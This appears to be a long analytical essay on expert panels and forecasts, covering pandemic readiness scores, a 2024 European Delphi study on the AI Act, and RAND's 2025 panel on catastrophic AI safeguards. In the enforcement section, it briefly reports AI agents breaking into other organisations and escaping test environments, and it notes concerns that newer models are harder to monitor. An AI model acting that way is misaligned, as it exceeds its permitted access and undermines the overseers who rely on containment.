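Later events barely tested the panel's answers, because most of the items were advice rather than predictions. The closest to a prediction was the claim, accepted by 97 percent, that vaccination alone would not end COVID-19 as a threat to public health. When the WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023, most governments had already dropped their compulsory measures. Opponents of those measures could argue that this proved the panel wrong. Panelists could reply that immunity from infection had helped, that people were still dying, and that the WHO's director-general had said the disease remained a global health threat. Both readings remain possible because the statement does not specify what would count as the end of the threat.

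### Scores that a pandemic could check

Lazarus's panel advised governments on what to do. The Global Health Security Index, published three years earlier, had tried to score how well each government could do it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit released the index in October 2019, a few months before the WHO declared COVID-19 a global emergency. Researchers answered the same questions about 195 countries, largely from public documents, and combined the answers into a score out of 100 with weights based on expert judgement. The index is not a Delphi study. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

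Both countries then suffered very high death tolls, and researchers soon compared the scores with outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths up to July 2020 with both the index and the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review in which outside experts and a country's own officials rate its defences against epidemics. The two sets of scores correlated closely with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths per million (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation). The correlation with deaths was also in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths per million.

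The correlation of 0.82 shows that two groups of evaluators, working separately, looked for similar things, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff, but not that those things reduce deaths.

Raw death counts were a poor test of the readiness scores, though, because countries differ in how completely they count deaths and in how old their people are. In an invented example, Ready Country reports 1,800 COVID-19 deaths per million and Unready Country reports 600. But Ready Country counts 90 percent of its COVID-19 deaths and Unready Country only 40 percent, so the true figures are 2,000 and 1,500. Ready Country also has many more old people, who are much more likely to die if infected. With Unready Country's age structure, it would have lost 800 per million, just over half of Unready Country's toll.

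The real data showed a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared deaths 300 days after each country's first reported case, adjusting for national income. Each additional 10 percent on the index was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths. After a correction for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, with about 10 percent fewer. Better prepared countries also kept more complete records, which made their results look worse before the corrections. The uncertainty was large at every step, and the last estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of almost 20 percent.

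Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, reached a similar explanation with different methods. They used a severity measure derived from an epidemic model, several statistical methods, and excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes above that expected in normal years. They attributed the apparently worse outcomes in high-scoring countries largely to oversimplified analysis and misclassified deaths, together with those countries' older populations and earlier epidemics.

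Two studies using the same index and the same countries could have drawn opposite conclusions if one was published in June 2020 and the other in July 2021. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom, where records are fairly good. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). High-scoring countries may have been hit first, perhaps because they had more international travel, and the others caught up. Vaccines were also available by July 2021, and high-scoring countries may have distributed them better.

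Comparing countries by days since their first case removes much of that head start. The link was also strongest early on. At 100 days, each additional 10 percent on the index went with 16 percent fewer deaths, after correction for missing deaths and age. The Joint External Evaluation's scores for detecting outbreaks showed the largest difference, with 27 percent fewer deaths. A stronger early link makes sense if preparation mainly gives governments time, and how they use it depends on other things.

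These corrections answer the charge that the index was worthless or ranked countries in reverse, but they do not make it a good forecast of how an individual country would do. All of these studies compare whole countries, which differ in many ways besides their scores, and researchers can get quite different results depending on which date, countries and adjustments they choose. In July 2026, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still described the large differences between countries as not fully explained.

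### Having a capacity and using it

A single score also hides how the parts of readiness depend on one another. Suppose an index gives a country 95 for its laboratories, 90 for its plans and 20 for public trust, with weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent. The total is 78, which looks strong. But if laboratories must find the virus, officials must follow the plan and the public must cooperate, a failure at any step can make the whole response fail. If the three scores are treated as independent chances that each step works, the chance that all three work is 17 percent. Even if experts judge the importance of each part well, the total can be misleading because adding the scores lets a strong part make up for a weak one.

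The index also measured what countries had in place in 2019, before their leaders made the decisions in 2020 that the death toll depended on. A law that allows a government to close borders or buy masks has no effect until an official uses it, and that official may act slowly or doubt the warnings. Evaluators can read the law in advance, but it is much harder for them to rate the judgement of future leaders, since public health experts have no special skill at predicting who will be elected.

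The United States had more laboratory capacity than almost any other country, but its first serious failure was in testing. In early February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, sent test kits to state laboratories, many of which found that one component gave unreliable results. University and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests, but emergency rules required them to get federal authorisation first, until the Food and Drug Administration relaxed that requirement on 29 February. For most of February, the country could test very few people, and the virus spread largely undetected.

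## Experts on European AI governance, 2024

In the spring of 2024, the European Union was about to adopt its AI Act, a law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and separate duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked 29 European specialists what they wanted from AI governance in the following years and what they expected to get. They used a Policy Delphi, so they were looking more for differences of opinion than for consensus.

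### Informed advocates

Murray Turoff, an operations researcher for the US government, introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969, published an account of it in 1970, and restated it in the book he edited with Linstone in 1975. He thought a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An economist can estimate what a ban would cost, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the ban is worth it. Turoff therefore wanted facilitators to recruit a panel, usually of ten to fifty people, from every side of an issue and to include a few devil's advocates. The panel would supply the options and the strongest arguments for and against each, and leave the decision to someone else.

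The facilitator first states the issue, collects the options and finds out where the panelists disagree. She then asks for their reasons, has the whole panel judge those reasons, and asks everyone to rate the options again. Turoff estimated that this takes five rounds on paper, although most facilitators use three or four by drafting the obvious options themselves.

Panelists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and confidence, meaning how sure they are that it is true. For example, a campaigner and a company lawyer might both rate the option "The regulator should test every large AI model before release" as infeasible, though only the campaigner finds it desirable. Both might rate the argument "The regulator could never hire enough engineers" as very important but be unsure whether it is true. The facilitator then knows that recruitment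 figures could change their minds about feasibility, but probably not about desirability. Turoff considered it essential to distinguish disagreements caused by missing information from those caused by different interests.

Turoff allowed panelists to answer "no judgment" but not "neutral", because he wanted them to think until they could take a side. If the votes were polarised, the facilitator was to point this out and ask for more comments. He also saw value in a panel that moved from agreement to disagreement, since its members might have discovered that the issue was harder than they had thought.

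He recommended a simple measure by Jerry Schneider, a regional planner, for finding the items that divide interest groups most. The facilitator finds the difference between the average ratings of each pair of groups, then adds up the differences. If officials average 4, campaigners 4.5, academics 3.5 and companies 2, the six differences add up to 8. If the companies had also averaged 4, the total would be 3.

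### Twenty-nine people and two questionnaires

Ojanen and colleagues, who work at the think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku, tested their questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they invited 203 people to take part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, which closed in June.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
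| Policymakers (European Commission and Parliament) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Academics | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Campaign groups and think tanks | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 19 | 12 |

Ojanen and colleagues report that 63 percent of the panel in round 2 were returning respondents. The retention rate was lower, at 55 percent (12 of the original 22 people). Both industry respondents left, and one new industry respondent replaced them.

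The second questionnaire contained new questions and only a general account of the earlier findings, so panelists never saw the group's ratings or rated an item twice. Ojanen and colleagues give good reasons for this. They wanted a wide range of views, and newcomers had no earlier answers to revise. But Turoff's panelists were supposed to judge one another's reasons and then reconsider, and this panel never reached that stage. The study was closer to two linked polls than to a full Delphi. Panelists felt no pressure to move toward the group's median, but the results do not show which opinions they would have kept after hearing opposing arguments.

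Ojanen and colleagues measure consensus by the combined share of the two adjacent answers on a five-point scale that together drew the most votes. A share above 80 percent counts as high consensus, above 70 percent as medium and above 60 percent as low. The pair may include the neutral answer, which Turoff would not have offered. Nine of the 22 panelists thought it "unlikely" that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models within a few years, and nine answered "neutral". Together these make 82 percent, so the paper reports a high consensus for "neutral to unlikely", although only ten panelists thought the restrictions unlikely or very unlikely.

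### What the panel wanted and what it expected

The 22 panelists could each choose up to three prominent risks of AI for democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation, nine discrimination and seven job losses. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems. Asked about gaps in EU policy, 12 panelists also named the power of the largest American companies and their influence over regulators. Ten named each of the following: weak citizen participation, a lack of international bodies, and too little investment in public infrastructure. Three named excessive regulation.

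The first questionnaire also contained eight statements about the future, which the panelists rated for desirability and probability from 1 to 5.

| Statement, shortened | Average desirability | Average probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as panels | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
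| Public infrastructure and open-source systems form a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies and workers away | 1.86 | 2.64 | −0.78 |
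| AI develops too fast for governments, which leaves regulatory gaps | 1.67 | 4.18 | −2.51 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a desirability-probability gap. It is clearest for global governance, which 18 of 21 respondents considered desirable and only 6 of 22 considered likely. They attribute the gap mainly to the speed of AI development and to talk of an AI race, in which slowing down to consult citizens or negotiate a treaty looks like losing. They also mention that politicians often lose votes over long-term reforms before anyone sees the benefits.

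The gap between desirability and probability is real, but Ojanen and colleagues overstate it when they write that the panel considered these desirable measures the "most improbable". Of the six hopeful statements in the table, the panel rated the one about restrictions on larger models both least probable and least desirable. The average probability ratings for citizen participation and global governance, 2.8 and 2.9, are also close to the middle of the scale, so the panel was doubtful about them but did not rule them out. The differences in the last column are only a rough guide, because a 4 for desirability and a 4 for probability do not measure the same thing.

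The size of the gap also depends on who answers. A panel with more company lawyers might have made the same forecasts but found new rules less desirable, which would have narrowed the gap. In an earlier Delphi study of AI ethics by Bernd Stahl and others, citizens' juries and formal regulation were among the least popular measures.

Turoff asked about feasibility, whereas this panel rated probability, and the two can differ widely. Citizen panels are feasible, since the Commission held one on virtual worlds in 2023. If experts think new ones are unlikely, that is probably because officials don't want them or doubt their usefulness. A low probability for a global treaty might instead mean that governments want one but can't agree on it. A legislator would respond differently in each case, but the ratings alone don't show which explanation is right. RAND's 2026 panel on American safeguards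 rated feasibility directly.

In written comments, several panelists said that citizen participation would be a token gesture unless officials chose carefully where to use it. One wanted institutions that could act on the results to be in place before anyone convened more panels.

On another question, the panelists ranked five priorities for AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues report that transparency and fairness came first and citizen participation last, but the rank totals were 59, 63, 63, 64 and 66, so Kendall's *W* is about 0.006 and the panelists had practically no common order. The rankings therefore can't support Ojanen and colleagues' suggestion that the panelists may have preferred technical rules when they had to choose. Respondents also complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped them from the second round.

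The second questionnaire covered more practical choices. For global cooperation, the panelists rated technical standards (an average of 3.63 for importance) and international agreements (3.58) well above work through the United Nations (2.79). They disagreed most about a new scientific body for AI, with an interquartile range of 3 in their ratings. In industrial policy, they favoured public computing infrastructure (4.42) and stricter antitrust enforcement (4.32) over building up large European AI companies (2.79). One respondent thought a European competitor would face the same commercial pressures as an American one. Another wanted a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, with €100 billion in funding over ten years.

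Ojanen and colleagues found that panelists who gave similar scores for the overall risk of AI often had different dangers in mind. Some worried about near-term harm to society, and others about long-term threats to human survival. The second questionnaire included a question on whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the risks of the most advanced systems. The answers varied widely and averaged 2.68 out of 5.

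### Enforcement or wording

Eighteen panelists rated six things that might keep the EU's rules useful as the technology changes. Fifteen thought it important that the national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for general-purpose models, have enough resources. Twelve of them chose the highest rating, and the item averaged 4.44. Updating the rules through secondary legislation came next at 3.94. A definition of AI that does not favour particular technologies and the Act's risk-based approach each averaged 3.61. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision, came last at 3.39. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the Act's future depends more on enforcement and lasting political commitment than on its drafting.

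The rating is fairly weak evidence for this, because hardly anyone objects to "sufficient resources" when the question omits their cost. The panelists didn't have to choose between fifty more inspectors and a clearer definition. Some of the invited officials also worked in DG CONNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and may have been rating their own budget. But that can't explain the whole result, because even if all five policymakers gave the highest rating, the other 13 respondents would still have averaged 4.2.

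The panelists' reasons are more persuasive than their ratings because readers can check them against how earlier European laws have worked. Several pointed to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which they thought the Commission had enforced weakly and hardly amended. One noted that courts can interpret a law according to its purpose and so keep it up to date without new wording.

The lack of industry respondents affects some results more than others. Eighty percent of the panel opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues count this as high consensus, although their rule requires more than 80 percent. If five more industry respondents had taken part and supported self-regulation, the share opposed would have fallen below 65 percent. The item also combined technical standards, conformity checks and codes of practice in one statement, although Turoff had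 advised facilitators to split such statements.

The finding about enforcement resources is more robust. Their average rating would still have been 4.1 if five more industry respondents had all rated them a neutral 3. Ojanen and colleagues argue that companies share an interest in enforcement because they want legal certainty. This is only partly convincing, because a company that wants to know whether the law covers its model needs clear wording at least as much as a well-staffed regulator.

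Only 29 of the 203 people invited responded, so the study can't show what European experts in general think. The respondents may have been those who cared most about regulation. Even if the 18 people who rated enforcement resources had been a random sample, the share of all experts who consider those resources important could be anywhere from about 60 to 96 percent. The small panel matters less for the arguments it produced, since a single person can raise a good objection.

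### After the rules took effect

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable for much of the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are part of regulated products, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay supports the panel's view that political commitment matters, because legislators postponed duties that were already in the law. It also shows a weakness in the panel's second-ranked item, "Updating and amending the regulation", because amendments can postpone the regulation as well as extend it to new dangers.

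The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Providers have had duties under them since August 2025, but Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

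In July, days before these powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These incidents fit the panel's forecast that AI would develop faster than governments could respond. They also concerned the safety and security of advanced systems, which only five panelists had chosen among their top three risks. Those choices may still have been reasonable, because the question was about democratic societies and a break-in at a software company does little direct harm to democracy.

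The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered model safety and security, independent testing, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as distinct from general-purpose models, companies do not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. It is therefore not entirely clear how far companies were obliged to answer the August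 requests.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

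About four months after the first disclosures, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, although the Act requires providers to report serious ones without undue delay. Perhaps the companies had reported everything they thought the law covered and the Commission wanted to check, but either way it depended on them for the answer. Uuk summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The signatories are advocates, but their complaint matches the panel's main concern.

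Legal experts also disputed whether the Act applied at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act has exemptions for research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject that argument, more inspectors will not help. This dispute is the best evidence so far against playing down the importance of the law's wording, and an industry lawyer on the panel might well have raised it.

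In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had used them to request information but had not publicly opened a case against a provider of general-purpose models or fined one. The AI Office had also set up complaint and whistleblower channels and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

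The Omnibus's ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, adding another prohibition to the AI Act. Breaches can cost a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines for applying the ban, with a deadline of 8 January 2027.

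It is too early to score most of the panel's forecasts. The forecast about the AI Office becoming a powerful enforcer runs until spring 2029, and the Commission's record under another digital law suggests that the Office may have finished little by then. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that it issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 would reach preliminary findings in September 2029.

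## Which AI safeguards are wanted and which are feasible: RAND's 2025 panel

In January and February 2025, RAND asked a panel of American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might make an AI catastrophe less likely, on criteria that included desirability and feasibility. The European panel of 2024 had rated how likely its hopes were to come true, but a low probability could mean either that a measure was unworkable or that it was merely unpopular. Two studies from 2023 are even less help in telling these apart, because the researchers mainly asked experts what they wanted.

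### Two lists from 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should do to reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered. Respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in a single round.

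| What companies should do, shortened | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit models | 1.8 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a model | 0.9 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise their work | 0.7 |
| Avoid sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies | 0.4 |

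On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, and all but one respondent agreed with outside audits. They agreed least with practices that would require a company to open up to its rivals or slow down. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly overall (1.54) than academics did (1.16). Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, which makes this difference less surprising.

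The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. Sackman's complaint about snap judgements applies here, though few people need long to decide that a company should look for dangers before it releases a product. The more serious limitation is that the word "should" leaves out the cost and who would pay it. Someone who thinks OpenAI should hire an auditor may still oppose a law requiring it, or doubt that enough competent auditors exist.

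The other list came from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. It first put 22 questions about AGI to 55 leading experts, then turned their answers into proposals for a much larger group to rate. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) sets out 41 possible requirements, such as a licence for each AGI system, and five models of world governance. Participants rated them in a real-time Delphi from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

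### A Delphi study without rounds

In a real-time Delphi, a participant answers a question on a website, which then shows her the group's current median and interquartile range, along with the reasons other people have given. If her answer is far from the median, the site may flag it and ask her to explain. She can change her answer at once or return days later, when the median may have moved and someone may have replied to her argument. Theodore Gordon, who had run the 1964 forecasts with Helmer, described this version in 2006 in work with the software developer Adam Pease, after the Pentagon's research agency had paid for a faster way to collect judgements.

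The main gain is time. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panels waited about two months between rounds, while the Millennium Project collected answers from people in dozens of countries within seven weeks. Heiko von der Gracht built another platform of this kind, and he and his colleagues found that the two formats gave similar results.

But without rounds, the order in which people log in can affect the result. Suppose five panelists privately rate a proposal 8, 8, 4, 4 and 4 out of 10, a median of 4. Each enters a score halfway between their own rating and the median of the earlier answers, and never returns to revise it. If the two enthusiasts log in first, they enter 8 and 8, the other three enter 6, 6 and 5.5, and the final median is 6. If the three sceptics log in first, they all enter 4, the enthusiasts both enter 6, and the final median is 4. In a study with rounds, all five would answer before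 seeing anyone else's answers, so their order would make no difference.

A facilitator can limit the damage by saving everybody's first answer before the site reveals the median, and publishing those answers too. She can't so easily correct a badly worded question, because some people have already answered it and may not come back. Arguments posted late also reach fewer readers. Someone who logged in once in November never saw an objection posted in the last week of December, but her rating counts as much as that of someone who saw it.

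The Millennium Project reports that 338 people signed in and 229 of them gave at least one answer. Its later account, *Future AI* (2026), describes a survey of 335 people, which a reader could easily mistake for the number who answered. The participants were also partly self-selected, since the invitation in the project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) was addressed to everyone studying or working on the subject. The 229 respondents gave 2,109 answers, about nine each. If every rating counts as an answer, most of them must have skipped most of the items.

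One group of items concerned a United Nations agency that would approve countries' procedures for licensing AGI. Seventy percent of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the idea that people and automatic systems should be able to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Only 29 percent gave 9 or 10 to software inside every AGI that would let governments audit it continuously, but the Millennium Project still included the software in its recommendations for developers.

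The written comments were more informative than the ratings, which for this group of items did not measure whether a safeguard would work. One participant pointed out that an off switch could be triggered by human error or used by an attacker, and suggested switching off only parts of a system. Another objected that embedded software would do little about people who ignore laws and treaties.

Respondents rated the effectiveness of the five governance models, and none was a clear favourite. Fifty-one percent rated a partnership of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrower AI systems, as highly effective. A UN agency at the head of several others got 47 percent, and a decentralised AGI that nobody owns got 45 percent. The gap between the last two is at most five people, which is hardly enough evidence for a government to choose between putting a UN agency in charge and leaving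 nobody in charge.

### Eleven measures, three rounds

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked which measures would give people good reasons to act to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack, a biological weapon made with AI, or a loss of human control over AI. Their panel had 24 experts in AI technology and policy, all based in the United States, and the study had three online rounds.

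The panel was not very optimistic about any of the 11 categories and judged the desirability and feasibility of most of them to be uncertain. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors. The panelists also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

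Outside audits had almost unanimous support in the 2023 poll, but less than two years later RAND's panel judged mandatory audits to be among the least promising measures. These results are compatible because Schuett and colleagues asked what a responsible company should do, while RAND asked what a law or policy could bring about.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary on a site that digests think tanks' publications, reports that there were 16 experts and that they rated nearly all the categories desirable. This differs somewhat from Romanosky and colleagues' own account, which should count for more. The difference over desirability may come from different readings of the same numbers, since one writer could call an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale "desirable" and another could call it "uncertain".

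The two panel sizes may differ because 24 people began the study and 16 finished it, but neither account confirms this. If so, the panel lost a third of its members. Romanosky and colleagues report that panelists had become more sceptical by the end about the feasibility of most categories, but the panel would also have seemed more sceptical if its more hopeful members had left. The researchers could test this by comparing the first and last ratings of the people who stayed.

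The news could also have made the panel more sceptical. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. On 11 February, Vice President Vance warned an international summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A panelist who lowered her ratings in those weeks may have been responding to another panelist's argument or to the news. A control group that received no feedback would have helped to separate the two effects.

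### What "feasible" means here

A plan to require audits of AI models can fail in several ways. Auditors may not know how to tell whether a model is dangerous, there may be too few of them to examine every model before its release, or Congress may never pass the law. An engineer can judge the first obstacle and a former regulator the second, but neither has special skill at predicting how Congress will vote.

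The panel's ranking suggests that politics strongly influenced its judgments. A useful voluntary standard will usually require some outside checking, which the same auditors would do with the same tools whether or not a law required it. If the panelists had mainly doubted the auditors' competence, they should have been nearly as pessimistic about voluntary standards. They also had a recent failure to consider, the California governor's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to commission annual audits.

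Other objections to a mandate, though, may explain why the panel was unsure about desirability as well. A safety test written into law in 2025 might have been useless for the models of 2027. Companies might learn to pass the audit without becoming safer, and small developers would find the cost harder to bear than large ones would. Supporters of mandates reply that competition will push companies to drop voluntary safeguards when they become expensive. Both sides could accept a law that requires audits but lets a specialist agency update the tests, although that only helps if the agency has people who understand the models.

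A facilitator could separate these questions by asking about the law first and then its effects. She might ask how likely a state is to require annual audits by 2030, then tell the panel to assume the law has passed and ask what share of developers could find a qualified auditor within six months. If the panel thought the law unlikely, that would be a matter for campaigners and legislators, while a low share of developers able to find an auditor would be a reason to train auditors.

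### Why disclosure and voluntary standards came first

Incentives to find and disclose risks already have a model in software security. Many companies pay a "bug bounty" to outsiders who find a flaw in their software and report it privately, then repair the flaw before the finder publishes it. An AI company could likewise pay people who find, for example, a way to get bomb-making instructions out of its chatbot. It could start the programme next month without anyone's permission, and stop if it produced nothing useful.

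People who test a model without an invitation may have to break the company's terms of use. They can lose their accounts or be sued, and in some cases they may be prosecuted under the law against computer hacking. Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors, which would protect researchers who test in good faith. They also advise decision-makers to concentrate on measures that do not need the federal government, but a safe harbor only partly fits that description. A company can promise not to sue, and a state can change its own laws, but neither can bind a federal prosecutor. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but a researcher who makes a chatbot give dangerous advice can't be sure that this counts as security research.

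Disclosing a flaw also helps less with an AI model than with ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in a web browser by changing a few lines of code. But a dangerous capability that a model acquired in training may be spread across billions of numerical settings, and the developer may only be able to make it harder for users to access. If the developer has published those settings, it can't recall the downloaded copies.

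The case for voluntary standards depends on whether they later become law. Schuett and colleagues described a simple path in which companies try out different safeguards, the better ones become accepted practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators put them into law. ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the RAND study similarly calls voluntary standards scaffolding for later requirements. This is plausible, because a legislature can adopt an existing standard much more easily than it can write one. But a company may also support a voluntary standard to persuade legislators that no law is needed.

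The panel's favourites fill only some of the gaps in readiness. Disclosure improves knowledge of the danger, and standards provide methods that have been tried, but neither gives officials a duty to act, the power to stop a release or the staff to do it. According to ThinkTankWeekly, the panel also expected the measures to be most effective with developers (an average rating of 3.3), less so with users who mean no harm (3.0), and least with malicious users (2.3). The last rating makes sense, because someone planning an attack does not care about a bounty or a safety standard. Officials would still need a way to stop such a person directly, or to stop a developer from providing the means to attack.

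How "promising" a measure looks depends on both its benefit and its chance of adoption. For example, if mandatory audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 30 percent but have a 10 percent chance of becoming law, the expected reduction is 3 percent. Voluntary standards that would cut the risk by only 5 percent but have an 80 percent chance of wide use would rank higher, with an expected reduction of 4 percent. If the chance of an audit law rose to 20 percent, the expected reduction from audits would double to 6 percent and they would rank first. Such a ranking therefore depends on political forecasts, which go out of date quickly. The panel gave its ratings 13 months before RAND published them.

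### Whether a low rating holds a measure back

Readers of a RAND report on AI policy include legislators' staff, funders and campaign groups, who must choose what to work on. If they read that mandatory audits are infeasible, they may work on something else, and the audits then fail for lack of support.

Publishing an estimate of a bill's chances can help bring about the result. In a hypothetical case, ten organisations each want a law on audits. The bill has a 5 percent chance of passing if none of them campaigns for it, and each campaign adds four percentage points, so the chance is 45 percent if all ten campaign. Each organisation will campaign only if it expects a chance of at least 20 percent. If a panel publishes an estimate of 10 percent, nobody campaigns and the chance is 5 percent. If the panel publishes 30 percent, all ten campaign and the chance is 45 percent. Either estimate could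 seem fairly accurate afterwards, because the bill will probably fail in the first case and may well pass in the second.

Real campaigners do not always behave this way. Some will fight for a measure because experts call it hopeless, and some opponents will relax for the same reason. Some constraints also do not depend on what people believe. If only thirty people in the country can competently audit a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), optimism will not increase that number within a few months. The effect should be largest where the obstacle is mostly other people's expectations, as in a legislative vote.

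RAND's panel finished in February 2025 and the results were published on 25 March 2026, so the published ratings could not have influenced anything that happened in between. The panelists could still have acted on their own pessimism, since experts in AI policy often advise legislators. But 24 people with a common opinion probably had little effect on the fate of a state law.

### The states and the White House

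In September 2025, seven months after the panel finished, California enacted SB 53. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 passed even though it is mandatory, but otherwise it fits the panel's ranking fairly well. Most of its duties concern disclosure, which the panel thought most promising, although the state makes disclosure compulsory instead of rewarding it. The law sets no safety standard of its own, because each company writes the plan it has to follow. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. They could not have been reacting to RAND's report,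 so the removal is reasonable evidence that audits faced a real political obstacle in 2025.

The reporting duty is also narrow, mainly covering incidents that cause death or injury, or that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This helps explain why Nolan could write in September 2026 that no American law required OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done, even though California had a law on incident reports.

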